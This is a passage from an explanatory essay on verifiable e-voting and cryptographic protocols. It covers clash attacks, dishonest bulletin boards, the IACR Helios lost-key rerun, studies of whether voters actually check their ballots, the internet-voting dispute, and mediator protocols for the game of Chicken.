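sVote represented each answer by a prime number and encrypted the product. Suppose that 2 means yes and 3 means no on an important question, and 5 is the voter's answer to a minor one. If she votes yes, an honest device encrypts 2 × 5 = 10 and requests the codes for 2 and 5. A rigged device encrypts 3 × 5 = 15, which is a no, and requests the codes for 2 and 7.5. The proof covers only the product of the requested numbers, which is indeed 15.

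The voter would then get the right code for the important question and no valid code for the minor one. Haines and colleagues weren't sure that this would work in a real election. Version 1.0 returned no codes if any was invalid, but a corrupt server could ignore that rule and send the valid code. Even then, they thought it would be easier for the server to drop the altered vote than to get it counted. They recommended a separate proof for each answer, which would take considerably more computing.

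The program proved exactly what the specification required, so fixing the code would not have solved this problem. Moser, Mueller and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude, in a study of online voting for Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, that methods that each work properly still have to fit together correctly.

### One ballot for two voters

A voter who finds her ballot on the board can't tell whether another voter has been assigned the same one. Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2012) named the fraud that exploits this in *Clash Attacks on the Verifiability of E-Voting Systems*. A rigged system gives two voters the same receipt, both find it on the board, and the system fills the spare place with a fraudulent vote. This is an automated version of the shared-pseudonym trick that Benaloh and colleagues described. Researchers have proposed such attacks on the voting systems ThreeBallot and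 Wombat and on a variant of Helios.

Fresh randomness should make any two encrypted votes different, but rigged devices can use the same random number twice, producing identical ballots. A challenge audit wouldn't reveal this, since either ballot would open to the right vote. Smyth defines individual verifiability by whether two properly made ballots could be identical, so a system can meet the definition and still be open to a clash between rigged devices. The remedy is to give each ballot something the voter knows is unique. Her name on the board does this, but an alias works only if she can be sure nobody else has it.

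*The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) describes a variant that could have worked in a live Australian state election. The attacker needs to misdirect some voters' registrations, assign them PINs instead of letting them choose their own, and compromise some voters' devices. The attacker can then replace the vote of a party A supporter and have that voter unknowingly check an earlier supporter's vote instead.

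Australian voters rank the candidates, so two supporters of the same party may rank the lower places differently. A voter would notice the difference by using iVote's verification service, but not by contacting only the receipt service. However, many voters copy the ranking on their party's "How to Vote" card, so identical votes are common. The analysis concludes that the attack would substantially reduce the number of complaints, but probably not to zero.

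### Two versions of the bulletin board

A dishonest board can achieve the same result by showing different lists to different people. *Fixing the Achilles Heel of E-Voting* (Hirschi, Schmid and Basin, 2021) gives an example with three voters. Alice votes yes, and Bob and Carol vote no. The organisers, who control both the board and the count, want a tie.

| Who looks at the board | Ballots on the list | Result |
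|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice's and Bob's | 1 yes, 1 no |
| Bob | Alice's and Bob's | 1 yes, 1 no |
| Carol | Alice's and Carol's | 1 yes, 1 no |
| An independent auditor | Alice's and Bob's | 1 yes, 1 no |

Each voter finds their own ballot. The organisers attach a valid proof to each list, because each list contains one "yes" and one "no". The newspapers report the result that everyone saw on the board. Every check passes, but "no" would win if the organisers counted all three ballots.

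Every other check depends on the bulletin board. A proof of the count and a voter's search for her ballot protect the election only if both use the same list. For this reason, Rausch, Huber and Küsters (2025) argue in *Verifiable E-Voting with a Trustless Bulletin Board* that individual and universal verifiability together do not guarantee end-to-end verifiability when the board may be dishonest. *Cryptographic Security Analysis of E-voting* reaches the same conclusion about the two properties in general.

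Even without help from the people who count the votes, the board can show Bob his ballot just after he votes and then leave it out of the final list. He could catch this by checking again after the election, but the designers of Belenios, a system derived from Helios, told Hirschi and colleagues that it would be "illusory" to expect voters to do so. A full check of a Belenios election with 20,000 ballots also requires downloading about 400 megabytes of data. The usual e-mailed link for checking a ballot can make the omission harder to catch, because a personalised link identifies the visitor.

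Bob and Carol would discover the fraud if they compared their lists, but the voting instructions don't tell them to, and the board can target people who seem unlikely to try. The risk of discovery grows with the number of victims, though. If each victim has a 1% chance of noticing, the chance that none of a hundred victims notices is about 37%. Hirschi and colleagues found seven similar attacks on Civitas and Belenios, some of which also affect Helios. Earlier security proofs assumed a perfect board, so they missed these attacks.

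A signature on the list doesn't help if a dishonest authority signs two different lists. Hirschi and colleagues instead divide the board among several servers, some of which must be honest. Before signing, each server checks that everything readers have seen will also be in a single final list. Victoria had already used several servers for the board in its 2014 state election. *A Peered Bulletin Board for Robust Use in Verifiable Voting Systems* (2014) describes that design and notes that no secure board was generally available at the time.

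Rausch and colleagues don't require any server to be honest. Their board can still show people contradictory lists, but this creates cryptographic evidence that identifies a culprit, and the election's checks then reject the result. The board can also still drop every vote except one, so that the published result reveals that voter's choice. Their privacy proof therefore covers only attackers who are unwilling to risk being caught.

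### The lost key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for cryptographers, used Helios for its 2025 election. Three trustees each held part of the private key, and the system needed all three parts to decrypt the result. According to the association's statement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), this was meant to prevent any two trustees from accessing the result or individual votes without the third.

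After a month of voting for seven positions, one trustee, the cryptographer Moti Yung, turned out to have irretrievably lost his key, which the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Heise online's *WTF* reports that the election page showed his part was missing. Without it, nobody could decrypt the total. On 21 November 2025 the association announced that it could not obtain a result and immediately started a new election.

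For the rerun, any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result, and the association promised written procedures for looking after the keys. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him, according to the journalist Turner.

This was an operational failure that could be noticed without an audit. The mathematics worked as intended, and either a threshold like those Benaloh suggested or key backups like Louvain's could have saved the result.

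To put numbers on the trade-off between lost keys and conspiracies, suppose that each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key, independently of the others. If the count needs all three, the chance of getting no result is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. If it needs two of three, the count fails only when at least two keys are lost:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%.

The same arithmetic applies to dishonesty. Suppose that each trustee also has a 2% chance of being willing to decrypt individual ballots in secret.

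| Trustees needed | Chance of no result | Chance that enough trustees are corrupt to read ballots |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.008% |

By requiring only two of three trustees to decrypt the result, the association cut the risk of another failed count by a factor of about 50, but gave up its protection against two trustees conspiring. In the comments on *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025), one reader noticed the contradiction and another proposed requiring three of five. That would restore the protection and make a failed count even less likely, but it requires two more trustees who can keep a key safe. The calculation assumes that trustees make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if they all follow the same bad instructions for backing up their keys.

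## Do voters carry out the checks?

A few experts can check an election's count on everybody's behalf, but they can't check that a voter's ballot was recorded as she cast it, because only she knows what she chose and which confirmation code she received. Verifiable elections therefore need some ordinary voters to check their own ballots. Researchers have studied, in the laboratory and in real elections, whether voters do this.

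### Three systems in the laboratory

*Usability of Voter Verifiable, End-to-end Voting Systems* (Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues, 2014) tested Helios, Prêt à Voter and Scantegrity II on 37 adults in Houston. Each participant used all three systems in random order. The ballot had 21 races and six propositions. To spot mistakes, the researchers told participants how to vote. They also told them in advance that they would have to verify their votes. The participants were fairly experienced. Thirty-three had voted in a national election, and on average participants rated their computer skills at 8.2 out of 10.

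Test participants managed to cast only 58% of their 111 ballots, while many of the older voting methods that the same laboratory had tested reached 100%. Significantly more people believed they had voted than had done so, which is worse than an ordinary failure because someone who thinks she has voted won't ask for help. Only five of the 111 ballots contained a wrong choice, so choosing candidates was not the problem.

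Even fewer people verified their votes. With Helios, 16 of the 37 took a step the researchers counted as verification, but only eight of those had recorded their confirmation code. Without the code, a voter can see that the website lists a ballot but can't tell whether it is hers. With Scantegrity II, 14 people took such a step. Nine of them tried to copy all 27 codes from the ballot, and one person copied them all correctly.

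Prêt à Voter prints the receipt, so its users had nothing to copy. The paper's text doesn't state how many of them verified their votes, but a follow-up by Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues (2015), *From Error to Error*, puts the overall failure rate for verification at 53%. If both papers counted the same way, about 22 of the 37 participants verified their votes with Prêt à Voter. Participants also rated verification as easiest to use in Prêt à Voter and hardest in Helios, although the reported statistics imply that this comparison included only seven people.

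The follow-up found that the most common mistake with Helios was failing to log in after the browser had encrypted the ballot. Helios asks for the password last, and some participants may have thought their ballot was cast once it was encrypted. With the two paper systems, the most common mistake was failing to scan the ballot. The most common reason for not verifying a vote was not having cast one, so the 53% partly reflects the earlier failures to cast a ballot. If everyone who verified a ballot had also cast it, participants verified about four in five of the ballots they cast, but they did so because a researcher had asked them to.

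Scantegrity's designers objected to the test. *Scantegrity Responds to Rice Study on Usability* (McBurnett, Carback and colleagues, 2014) points out that the laboratory used a scanner and a separate ballot box, whereas in Takoma Park ballots could enter the box only through the scanner. All but one of the uncounted Scantegrity ballots went uncounted because the voter failed to scan the ballot or failed to put it in the box. The instructions, adapted from Takoma Park's, mentioned the scanner but not the box, and the researchers refused to answer questions about the procedure. The study also had no control group voting on ordinary scanned ballots with the same equipment.

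The designers have an interest in the outcome, but they are right that a control group was needed. Without one, nobody can tell how many of the lost ballots were due to the verification features. A later experiment with 33 students, *How Hard Can It Be to Place a Ballot Into a Ballot Box?*, compared two systems that differed only in their ballot boxes, and notes that users often ignored or bypassed a separate scanner. This supports the designers' objection but doesn't explain the copying errors, and McBurnett and colleagues accept that the online check needs more study.

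Nobody in the experiment had to carry out a challenge audit, which is the harder check and the only one in Helios that can reveal a device encrypting the wrong vote. The researchers also didn't alter any ballots, so the results don't show whether people who looked up their votes would have noticed a change.

### Takoma Park

The fullest field evidence comes from Takoma Park's city election of November 2009. Carback, Chaum and colleagues report in *Scantegrity II Municipal Election at Takoma Park* that 1,728 of the 10,934 registered voters cast ballots, and officials counted them all. Voters chose only a mayor and one council member, so they had far fewer codes to copy than the participants in Houston. The election website recorded checks on 81 different ballots. About 66 of these, or just under 4% of the votes, were checked before the deadline for complaints. The other 15 or so voters could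 have discovered an error, but could no longer report it through the official process.

This was a favourable place to try the system. Almost a third of residents over 25 had a graduate or professional degree, and the city newspaper had explained the online check. There were also instructions along the queue, in the booth and on the ballot. Even so, quite a few people left without realising that they could check their votes or needed to write down the codes. Some said they had deliberately skipped the instructions because they "knew how to vote". When the team began telling people about the check as they entered the building, fewer seemed unaware of it. *Innovation for accessible and secure voting* (Center for Civic Design, 2024) notes more generally that voters expect voting to be easy, so they may ignore attempts to educate them.

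Voters liked the system nonetheless. In 271 survey forms, they mostly agreed that it was easy to use, that they had confidence in it, and that the option to check online increased their trust in the result. The respondents were volunteers, so they may have been more enthusiastic than other voters. The option also seems to have reassured many people who never used it, which may be good for public confidence, but it would have reassured them just as much if the system had been rigged.

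One voter filed a complaint. He had written down a 0 where the website showed an 8, and he asked for clearer printing. He added that a less trusting person would have taken the mismatch as proof of fraud. After the complaint period, officials revealed all the codes on the cast ballots, and two independent auditors confirmed that the codes matched the commitments made before the election. The team concluded that the voter had misread the digit.

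Making codes easier to use can weaken them as evidence. After a trial election, the team replaced codes of letters and digits with three-digit numbers. Because of a programming error during the change, someone inventing a complaint could guess an unseen code about once in 360 attempts, instead of once in 1,000. The team noticed the error only after printing had begun, too late to start again.

A hand count then found 48 votes for mayor that the scanners had missed, out of 1,681, because people had marked the ballot outside the ovals. None of the online checks had led to a complaint about this. The codes were inside the ovals, so many of these voters probably had no code to look up. Takoma Park was able to count their votes because people read the paper ballots.

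In 2011 the city used Scantegrity II again, and McBurnett and colleagues report similar results. This time absentee voters could also try an online system, which Zagórski, Carback and colleagues (2013) describe in *Remotegrity*. Voters received a paper ballot and a card of scratch-off codes by post. They could enter their vote online, but the city counted only ballots that they also posted back. The election board had been leaning towards not using the system because it worried about security and procedures. The designers then proposed this arrangement, and the board agreed to it.

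Of 119 absentee voters, five submitted a ballot online. Two of those five never returned the paper ballot, so their votes did not count. They may only have been trying out the website, or they may have believed they had voted, as many people did in the Houston experiment, but five people are too few to tell which.

Helios has been used for real elections at Louvain and Princeton, and by the cryptographers' association whose trustee lost his key. Louvain's election shows that thousands of people can cast ballots with it outside a laboratory. But a count of completed ballots leaves out anyone who stopped just before logging in, and it doesn't show how many voters looked up their ballots afterwards.

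### When a few checks are enough

Carback and colleagues argue that the 66 checks in Takoma Park would probably have caught any fraud large enough to change the outcome. They omit the calculation, but the formula for challenge audits gives a rough idea, with q now the share of voters who look up their codes. Bruce Williams won the mayoral race by 1,000 votes to 664, so a cheat would have needed to switch 169 votes. If voters checked 3.8% of ballots at random, the chance that nobody checked any of those 169 is

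(1 − 0.038)^169 ≈ 0.14%.

The argument is weaker for the council seats. In Ward 6, Fred Schultz beat Navid Nasr by 138 votes to 61, and switching 39 votes would have reversed the result. At the same rate of checking, that fraud would have had about a 22% chance of escaping all the online checks. The hand count would probably still have exposed it, but that is a different safeguard, which doesn't use the codes.

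These figures rest on the assumption that a cheat can't tell who will check. In 2009, this was false for absentee voters. Officials did not want to mail them special pens, so their ballots carried no number for looking up codes online. The website listed their codes, but they had no practical way to find their own, and anyone planning to alter votes would have known which ballots were safe to alter. Voters at the polling station filled in their verification cards privately in the booth. McBurnett and colleagues see an advantage in leaving these cards unstamped, because a voter could prepare to check her ballot without an official finding out.

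Checkers can also become predictable after the vote. A website can record which ballots visitors look up and from which internet addresses, and a dishonest board can show those visitors one list and the auditors another. One Takoma Park voter worried that the government could use his internet address to work out how he had voted. Carback and colleagues thought rigging the scanner would be more direct, but such fears could still discourage people from checking.

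A voter who checks her ballot also has to notice any error. This seems easiest with a ballot-marking device, a touch-screen machine that prints a paper ballot for the voter to read before scanning it. The names are printed in plain English, so she doesn't need a code to check them. *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, by Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, measured how well people spot errors on these printouts. The Fulcrum quotes its conclusion that, unless poll workers intervene, "error detection and reporting rates are dangerously low". Gibson (2026), in *The real election tech vulnerabilities in 2026*, reports that about 23% of registered American voters live in places where these devices are the only way to vote in person.

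People who look up a code on a website may do better, since they have chosen to check and are looking for a difference. But they can also mistake their own copying errors for tampering. In Houston, eight of the nine people who tried to copy every Scantegrity code did not copy them all correctly, so an honest election could have looked dishonest to them.

q should include only voters who check, notice the error and report it in time. Suppose that 4% of voters check their ballots and a cheat alters 150 ballots. If every checker would notice and report an error in time, the cheat has about a 0.2% chance of escaping detection. If only half would notice and only half of those would report it in time, q falls to 1% and the chance rises to about 22%, even though the same proportion of voters check.

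In a large election, mistaken complaints could outnumber genuine ones. Takoma Park had one mistaken complaint from about 66 checkers. This is very weak evidence for a general rate, but if the same rate held in an election where 4% of a million voters checked, there would be about 600 mistaken complaints. Altering 2,000 votes would produce at most 80 genuine ones. Scantegrity lets officials reject most mistaken complaints, but Helios doesn't, so officials using Helios could easily overlook the genuine ones.

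A few checks are enough to expose cheating when the cheater must alter many votes, can't predict who will check, and can't dismiss the complaints as mistakes. They offer the least protection in close or small contests where people vote on their own devices.

### The dispute over internet voting

This matters most for public elections over the internet. In 2018 the US National Academies concluded that nobody should return marked ballots over the internet at that time, according to *Casting Votes Safely* (2024), a handout from Verified Voting, an American group that campaigns for paper ballots. In November 2025 the Mobile Voting Foundation, backed by Bradley Tusk, released VoteSecure, open-source software for voting by phone, and said that secure and verifiable mobile voting was now "within reach".

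Twenty-one computer scientists replied in January with CITP Blog's *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections* (2026), which argues that verification adds no useful security to any known internet voting system. A proper check requires a second device, which very few people will bother to use. Receipt-free checks are also confusing, because the best ones test only ballots that won't be counted. Voters who detect fraud can't prove it, and officials can't cancel an election because a few people report a problem.

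Rivest and Poorvi Vora, two of the signatories, helped run the verifiable election in Takoma Park. Signing was consistent with that work because Takoma Park's voters marked paper ballots under supervision and officials recounted them by hand, so the cryptography was an extra safeguard. With internet voting, the cryptography would have to replace the paper.

The statement also describes two flaws in VoteSecure. First, voters can check a ballot and then cast that same ballot. The checking program would probably run on a computer where they can install other software, which could extract the random number used to encrypt the vote. That number would give a vote buyer the same kind of receipt as in Helios. The second flaw, found by Vanessa Teague and Olivier Pereira, allows a clash attack, in which the system steals votes by assigning one ballot to more than one voter.

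Joe Kiniry and Daniel Zimmerman of Free and Fair, the company that built VoteSecure, had answered earlier criticism by writing that they shared many of the critics' goals, including resistance to coercion, but disagreed about what is achievable when nobody supervises the voting. The signatories take this to mean that the criticisms are accurate and that the developers know no better way. Free Speech For People's *Computer Security Experts Clap Back at Mobile Voting's Bradley Tusk* likewise reports that the developers conceded some unresolved weaknesses. The passage quoted in the statement is more guarded, though it does defend the system as about the best that unsupervised voting allows. It doesn't address whether that is good enough for a public election.

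Another developer, who leads the team building a voting system called DAVINCI, accepted in the comments that no cryptography can fully protect a vote on an infected phone. His system reduces how much voters must trust the organisers, because it requires a proof that each batch of votes was processed correctly. It also re-encrypts ballots to prevent receipts and lets people silently replace their votes. This means a voter can't easily check the exact contents of the stored ballot. He suggested using specially secured voting software and starting with decisions less important than national elections.

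Another comment asked why the statement ignored Estonia, which in 2007 became the first country to allow internet voting in national elections (Hao, Kreeger and colleagues, *Every Vote Counts*, 2014). A signatory replied that Estonia relies on national identity cards, which Americans don't have, and on the government and card issuer being honest. He granted that Estonia has long experience of resisting Russian cyberattacks, but said that an attack on voters' own computers remains possible. Past success is some evidence that a system can withstand attacks, but that evidence is weaker than it looks if victims would have trouble detecting or proving an attack.

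Remotegrity shows that the objection about proof, the strongest in the statement, doesn't apply to every design. Each voter's card has a final code under a scratch-off seal, and she reveals the code only after seeing the right vote on the bulletin board. If officials lock in a vote that she didn't approve, she can show that the seal is unbroken. They can't move her approval to a different vote either, because each new entry needs another code from the card, and her unused codes are still sealed. So she can prove misconduct without revealing how she voted.

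This protection requires mailing a physical card to every voter, and Takoma Park weakened it by making the final step optional. Zagórski and colleagues also say that resisting both coercion and infected computers at the same time is still an open problem. Only five people used the online system in their trial, too few to show much about whether the public would notice a false entry and keep the card as evidence.

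Coles cited the scientists' statement in testimony urging legislators in Maryland, Takoma Park's state, not to allow the electronic return of ballots. For public elections, the evidence from voters supports the scientists. Few people check, some who do make mistakes, and most internet systems give officials no good way to tell a mistake from fraud. DAVINCI's developer has a better case for smaller organisations, where a suspicious result is easier to put right. The cryptographers' association could vote again when it lost a key, but a country can't rerun a national election every time someone complains.

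## Can ballots do a mediator's work?

A mediator in the game of Chicken draws a pair of moves at random and tells each driver only their own move, two jobs that election officials don't have. Cryptographers have shown that shuffling and sealing, the basic tools of a secret ballot, can do both, so in theory the drivers don't need to trust a mediator. However, replacing the mediator with this procedure can change how people play, even if the procedure makes no mistakes and reveals no secrets.

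### A shuffled list for two drivers

Two players who can only talk to each other cannot replace a mediator if both have unlimited computing power. Bárány showed that they can achieve no more than a lottery among the game's Nash equilibria. In Chicken, such a lottery gives the drivers at most about 4.67 each if they share equally, compared with 5 each from following the mediator's advice. Dodis and colleagues avoided this limit in 2000 by assuming that neither player can break the other's encryption.

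Suppose that Alice and Bob are the drivers. They start with a public list of the permitted pairs, (C, C), (C, D) and (D, C), with Alice's move first. The protocol works like this:

1. Alice secretly shuffles the list, encrypts every move with her own public key and sends Bob the encrypted pairs. She adds a zero-knowledge proof that she has only shuffled and encrypted the list.
2. Bob secretly picks one pair. He re-encrypts Alice's half so that she can't tell which pair it came from, sends it to her, and proves that he took it from the list.
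3. Alice decrypts it and learns her move.
4. Alice reveals Bob's half of every pair, along with the random numbers she used to encrypt them. Bob checks the pair he picked and reads his move.

If Alice's shuffled order is (D, C), (C, C), (C, D) and Bob picks the second pair, Alice decrypts a C. Two of the pairs begin with C, so she can't tell whether Bob's move is C or D. Bob sees that his own column reads C, C, D, so his move is C. Alice's column is still encrypted, so he can't tell whether her move is D or C. Each driver knows exactly as much as if an honest mediator had privately told them to play C.

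The protocol also makes the draw fair as long as either Alice or Bob is honest. If Alice shuffles at random, Bob gets a random pair whichever position he picks, and if Bob picks at random, Alice's order makes no difference. So neither of them can choose (D, C) every time the way the biased mediator did. If the announced rule gives some pairs higher odds, they can list those pairs more than once.

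A mix-net server shuffles ballots as Alice does and re-encrypts them as Bob does, and Dodis and colleagues note that their zero-knowledge proofs are essentially those used in mix-nets. The main difference is that election officials decrypt the whole list at the end, while Alice decrypts only her half of the chosen pair.

Alice learns her move before Bob learns his, so she could stop if she didn't like hers. Dodis and colleagues deal with this by having Bob punish her with whatever move holds her to the lowest payoff, which in Chicken means driving on. Her best response is to give way and receive 2, less than the 4 she could expect after hearing C. Bob would willingly carry out this threat, since it earns him 7. In other games the punishment may also hurt the punisher, which gives a cheat reason to doubt the threat.

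### Envelopes and a ballot box

*Verifiably Secure Devices* (Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali, 2008) uses paper instead of encryption. Each small envelope holds a number from 1 to 5, and each large envelope holds up to five small ones. A ballot box shuffles identical envelopes, like a bingo machine, so nobody knows their new order. A person or machine, called the device, handles the envelopes at a table in front of the players.

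The device follows a published script, and the players can see which envelopes it handles at each step. The device may look inside an envelope and reseal it, or rearrange envelopes out of sight, but after these partly hidden steps the script always has a public step that would expose a mistake.

To draw the advice for Chicken, the device can prepare three large envelopes in public, one for each permitted pair of moves. Each large envelope contains a small envelope for the first driver and another for the second. The ballot box shuffles the large envelopes. The device opens one, hands each driver their small envelope, still sealed, and destroys the other two large envelopes. The drivers can see that the draw was fair, but each learns only their own move.

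If the rule depends on private reports, the players submit them with envelopes too. For a yes-or-no question, the device publicly prepares one large envelope that stands for 0 and another that stands for 1. The player takes both behind their back and returns them either in the same order or swapped. The device keeps the first and destroys the second. Because the device made both envelopes in public, the player cannot submit an invalid report, so this step serves the same purpose as the proof that an encrypted ballot contains 0 or 1.

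The device must then apply the rule without opening the reports. It stores each bit as a row of five small envelopes, with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 standing for 0 and 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 standing for 1. Each row represents a way of rearranging five objects. Barrington had shown that a computer can do logic on bits by combining such rearrangements and reversing them. The device reverses one as follows:

1. It places a second row, containing 1 to 5 in order, under the first. It seals each small envelope together with the one below it in a large envelope.
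2. The ballot box shuffles the five large envelopes, and the device unpacks them into two rows again.
3. The device privately reads the first row and reseals it. It packs up the pairs once more and secretly sorts them so that the first row runs from 1 to 5.
4. It unpacks the pairs and publicly opens the first row.

If the original row stood for 1, the contents change like this:

| | First row | Second row |
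|---|---|---|
| Before the shuffle | 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| After sorting | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 5, 3, 4 |

The second row, which stays sealed, now contains the reverse of the original rearrangement. The device doesn't learn the bit, because the ballot box shuffled the numbers before the device read them. The players see 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in the first row, which proves that the device sorted the pairs correctly. They would see the same numbers if the bit had been 0, and the whole public record is the same whatever the players report and whatever the device advises.

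Preparing one envelope for every possible combination of reports would be simpler, but two players with reports of 150 bits each would need 2^300 envelopes, more than there are particles in the universe. *Perfect Implementation* (Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali, 2010) describes a related method that needs at most 309 envelope operations for each basic logical step. A rule with a thousand steps might take about 300,000 operations. Nobody is likely to do that many by hand, but the number grows only in proportion to the length of the calculation.

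The 2010 paper uses an auction to show why mediators need both secrecy and checks. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidders normally do best to bid what the item is worth to them. Suppose someone bids $1,000, and an auctioneer who opened the bids in private announces a price of $999. The winner can't tell whether anyone bid $999, and a bidder who expects the auctioneer to invent a bid will bid less. If the auctioneer instead opens every bid in public, people who want to keep their valuations private may bid falsely. Either way, the item may not go to the bidder who values it most.

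With the envelope method, bidders have to trust the ballot box but not the auctioneer's honesty or discretion. Izmalkov and colleagues point out that lotteries and casinos already rely on shuffling machines when the stakes are high. But the bidders must all be in the same place to make sure nobody peeks into the envelopes.

The device also solves a problem with participants who leave. In some earlier protocols, each player held an essential piece of the calculation, so one departure could stop it, just as one lost key stopped the cryptographers' election. Izmalkov and colleagues imagine a government that sells its gas industry and then its oil industry in linked auctions. If a bidder leaves halfway through, others may already have sold assets to pay for what they won, so the government can't simply start again. With the 2008 method, all the envelopes are on the table once the players have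 submitted their reports, and another device can take over at any step.

### How a random bit changes the game

Izmalkov and colleagues use a four-by-four game to show why it matters that the public record is the same every time, even if it reveals nothing about reports or advice. Two players, Row and Column, sit in separate rooms. Row presses A, B, C or D, and Column presses E, F, G or H.

| Buttons pressed | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
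|---|---|---|
| A and E | 100 | 0 |
| B and F | 0 | 100 |
| C and G | 4 | 4 |
| C and H | 1 | 5 |
| D and G | 5 | 1 |
| D and H | 0 | 0 |
| Any other pair | Minus infinity | Minus infinity |

The buttons C, D, G and H make up a game of Chicken. Society wants the players to stick to those four, so a mediator draws (C, G), (C, H) or (D, G) with equal probability and tells each player only their own move. (The paper lists (C, G) twice in one place, but its payoffs and the rest of the discussion fit these three pairs.) If both obey, each expects

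(4 + 1 + 5) ÷ 3 = 10/3.

Both would rather toss a coin between (A, E) and (B, F), which would give each of them 50 on average. But that requires a random bit they can both see, and the mediator's advice doesn't contain one.

Suppose Row and Column agree in advance to translate the advice into the moves they prefer, and Row decides to play A after hearing C. Column may have heard G or H, and must play E in both cases to avoid disaster. But when Column hears G, Row may have heard D, so Row must also play A after hearing D. They therefore always end up at (A, E), and Column gets nothing. If Row instead decides to play B after hearing C, they always end up at (B, F), and Row gets nothing.

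The players can escape the rule if an earlier protocol by the same researchers replaces the mediator, even though that protocol is also correct and private. At one point, it publicly opens five shuffled envelopes. The players can't learn anything about the advice from the numbers inside, but they can agree beforehand to play A and E if the 1 comes before the 2, and B and F otherwise. They then ignore the advice and collect an average of 50 each.

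Izmalkov and colleagues compare this shared randomness to the pollution from producing energy. Their 2008 device avoids it by reading the shuffled row in private and opening it only after sorting, when the players already know what they will see. The device reads some random numbers, but the script gives it no way to reveal them before the players move.

The protocol of Dodis and colleagues can't keep Row and Column to the game of Chicken either, since it requires them to exchange messages. They could run the same protocol on a different list, containing (A, E) and (B, F). This would help the players but hurt whoever the rule was meant to protect. In an auction, for instance, two bidders could use a shared random bit to decide which of them will bid low this time.

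People can find shared random bits almost anywhere, such as in lottery results or the last digit of a share price. So a clean public record protects the rule only if somebody also isolates the players, which is why Row and Column have separate rooms. Election methods make isolation harder because they publish encrypted data and random audit draws. A mediator that published its proofs on a bulletin board would give its participants plenty of random bits to coordinate with.

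### Threats that nobody would carry out

Even players who want to follow the advice on average may dislike a particular recommendation, so a protocol has to discourage them from quitting partway through. The punishment used by Dodis and colleagues can fail to do this because it can be an empty threat, one that the player making it would not want to carry out. A punishment that is a Nash equilibrium avoids this problem, since a player who expects the other to follow it has no reason to do anything else.

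Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen (2013), in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, proved how much such punishments can achieve. A two-player protocol without empty threats can match a mediator's average payoffs only if some correlated equilibrium has those payoffs and none of its recommendations leaves the player who hears it expecting less than in that player's worst Nash equilibrium. With suitable cryptography, this condition is also sufficient. Chicken meets it, because a driver who hears C expects 4 and the worst Nash equilibrium gives that driver 2.

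Hubáček and colleagues show that for every number of moves from four upwards, there are other games where both players would prefer the mediator's advice but no such protocol can match it. They start with a game in which private advice beats every Nash equilibrium, and add one safe move for each player. Both playing safe is then the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each player slightly less than the first player's average from the advice.

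With suitable payoffs, for example, the advice is worth about 3.32 on average to the first player and 3.65 to the second, while playing safe together pays each 3.1. But one of the recommendations is worth only 2.5 to the first player. After hearing it, that player would welcome a "punishment" of 3.1. (The printed proof sets the payoff for playing safe alone too high, so players would abandon the advice, but a lower payoff repairs it.)

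Giving both players their advice at the same moment doesn't help. A player with a bad recommendation can wait until the protocol has finished and then show the other player everything they received. The advice is then no longer private, so the only stable ways to continue are Nash equilibria or lotteries among them. Each of these gives the player who revealed the advice at least the payoff of their worst Nash equilibrium, which is more than the recommendation was worth.

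The player's record of the protocol is the mediator's version of a voting receipt. It proves what advice the player received, and it is useful because the other player can check it. Hubáček and colleagues leave open whether a realistic model could rule out this move. Izmalkov and colleagues mention a physical remedy in which the device briefly shows each player the number in their envelope and then destroys the envelope. A player can still say what they saw, but the other player has no reason to believe them.

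Hubáček and colleagues also show that private advice needs stronger cryptography than a shared coin toss. They consider a version of Chicken in which the fair three-way draw gives each driver a payoff of 14. Any protocol that achieves this without a mediator could be used to build oblivious transfer, in which one person offers several items and another takes one. The first person doesn't learn which item the other took, and the second learns nothing about the rest.

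### Private or public advice on a blockchain

Two recent proposals use smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and can hold deposits. Barakbayeva, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria*, keep the advice private and use oblivious transfer to deliver it. In Chicken, their first protocol would work as follows:

1. Alice and Bob pay deposits. Alice gets a secret random number from a separate service, which determines whether her own move is C or D. She can prove later that she didn't change the number.
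2. Alice lists the moves that Bob may receive. If hers is C, the list is C, D. If hers is D, Bob's move must be C, and she writes it twice so that the length of the list doesn't give her away.
3. She shuffles the list and commits to it and to her random number. Bob takes one entry by oblivious transfer.
4. After both have moved, they reveal their secrets. If Alice has cheated, Bob can claim her deposit.

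Alice could cheat by writing C, C after hearing C. Bob would then always give way, and she could drive on for a payoff of 7 instead of the 4 she could expect by obeying. Bob would discover this only after the game, so her deposit must be worth more to her than the 3 points she would gain. A second protocol adds zero-knowledge proofs, which let Bob check the list before he moves.

Each draw costs about $4.30 in blockchain fees if both players follow the rules. In a dispute, the first protocol costs more as the list gets longer, while the second costs about $14 regardless of length. These fees seem reasonable for a valuable transaction, but both protocols work only for two players, and Alice has to trust the random number service not to reveal her number to Bob.

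They also make everyone's advice public after the game, which could expose private reports if the advice depended on them. Alice can also show Bob her number and its proof before they move. If she always did this after hearing D, Bob could infer from her silence that she had heard C. He would then drive on even if his own advice was C, and the drivers could no longer reach (C, C).

Hubáček and Yeo avoid that problem by giving up private advice and using deposits instead. Their contract has no access to what happens in the game, so it depends on each player's report about the other. A complaint destroys only the other player's deposit. If it destroyed both, a player who was cheated would lose their own deposit by complaining and would probably keep quiet.

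A player's report doesn't affect their own deposit, so they neither gain nor lose money by being honest. Hubáček and Yeo suggest that players will report honestly to protect their reputations. The players must also report simultaneously, so that neither can react to the other's report. In practice, they would encrypt their reports with a time-lock puzzle, which takes a known amount of computing time to solve.

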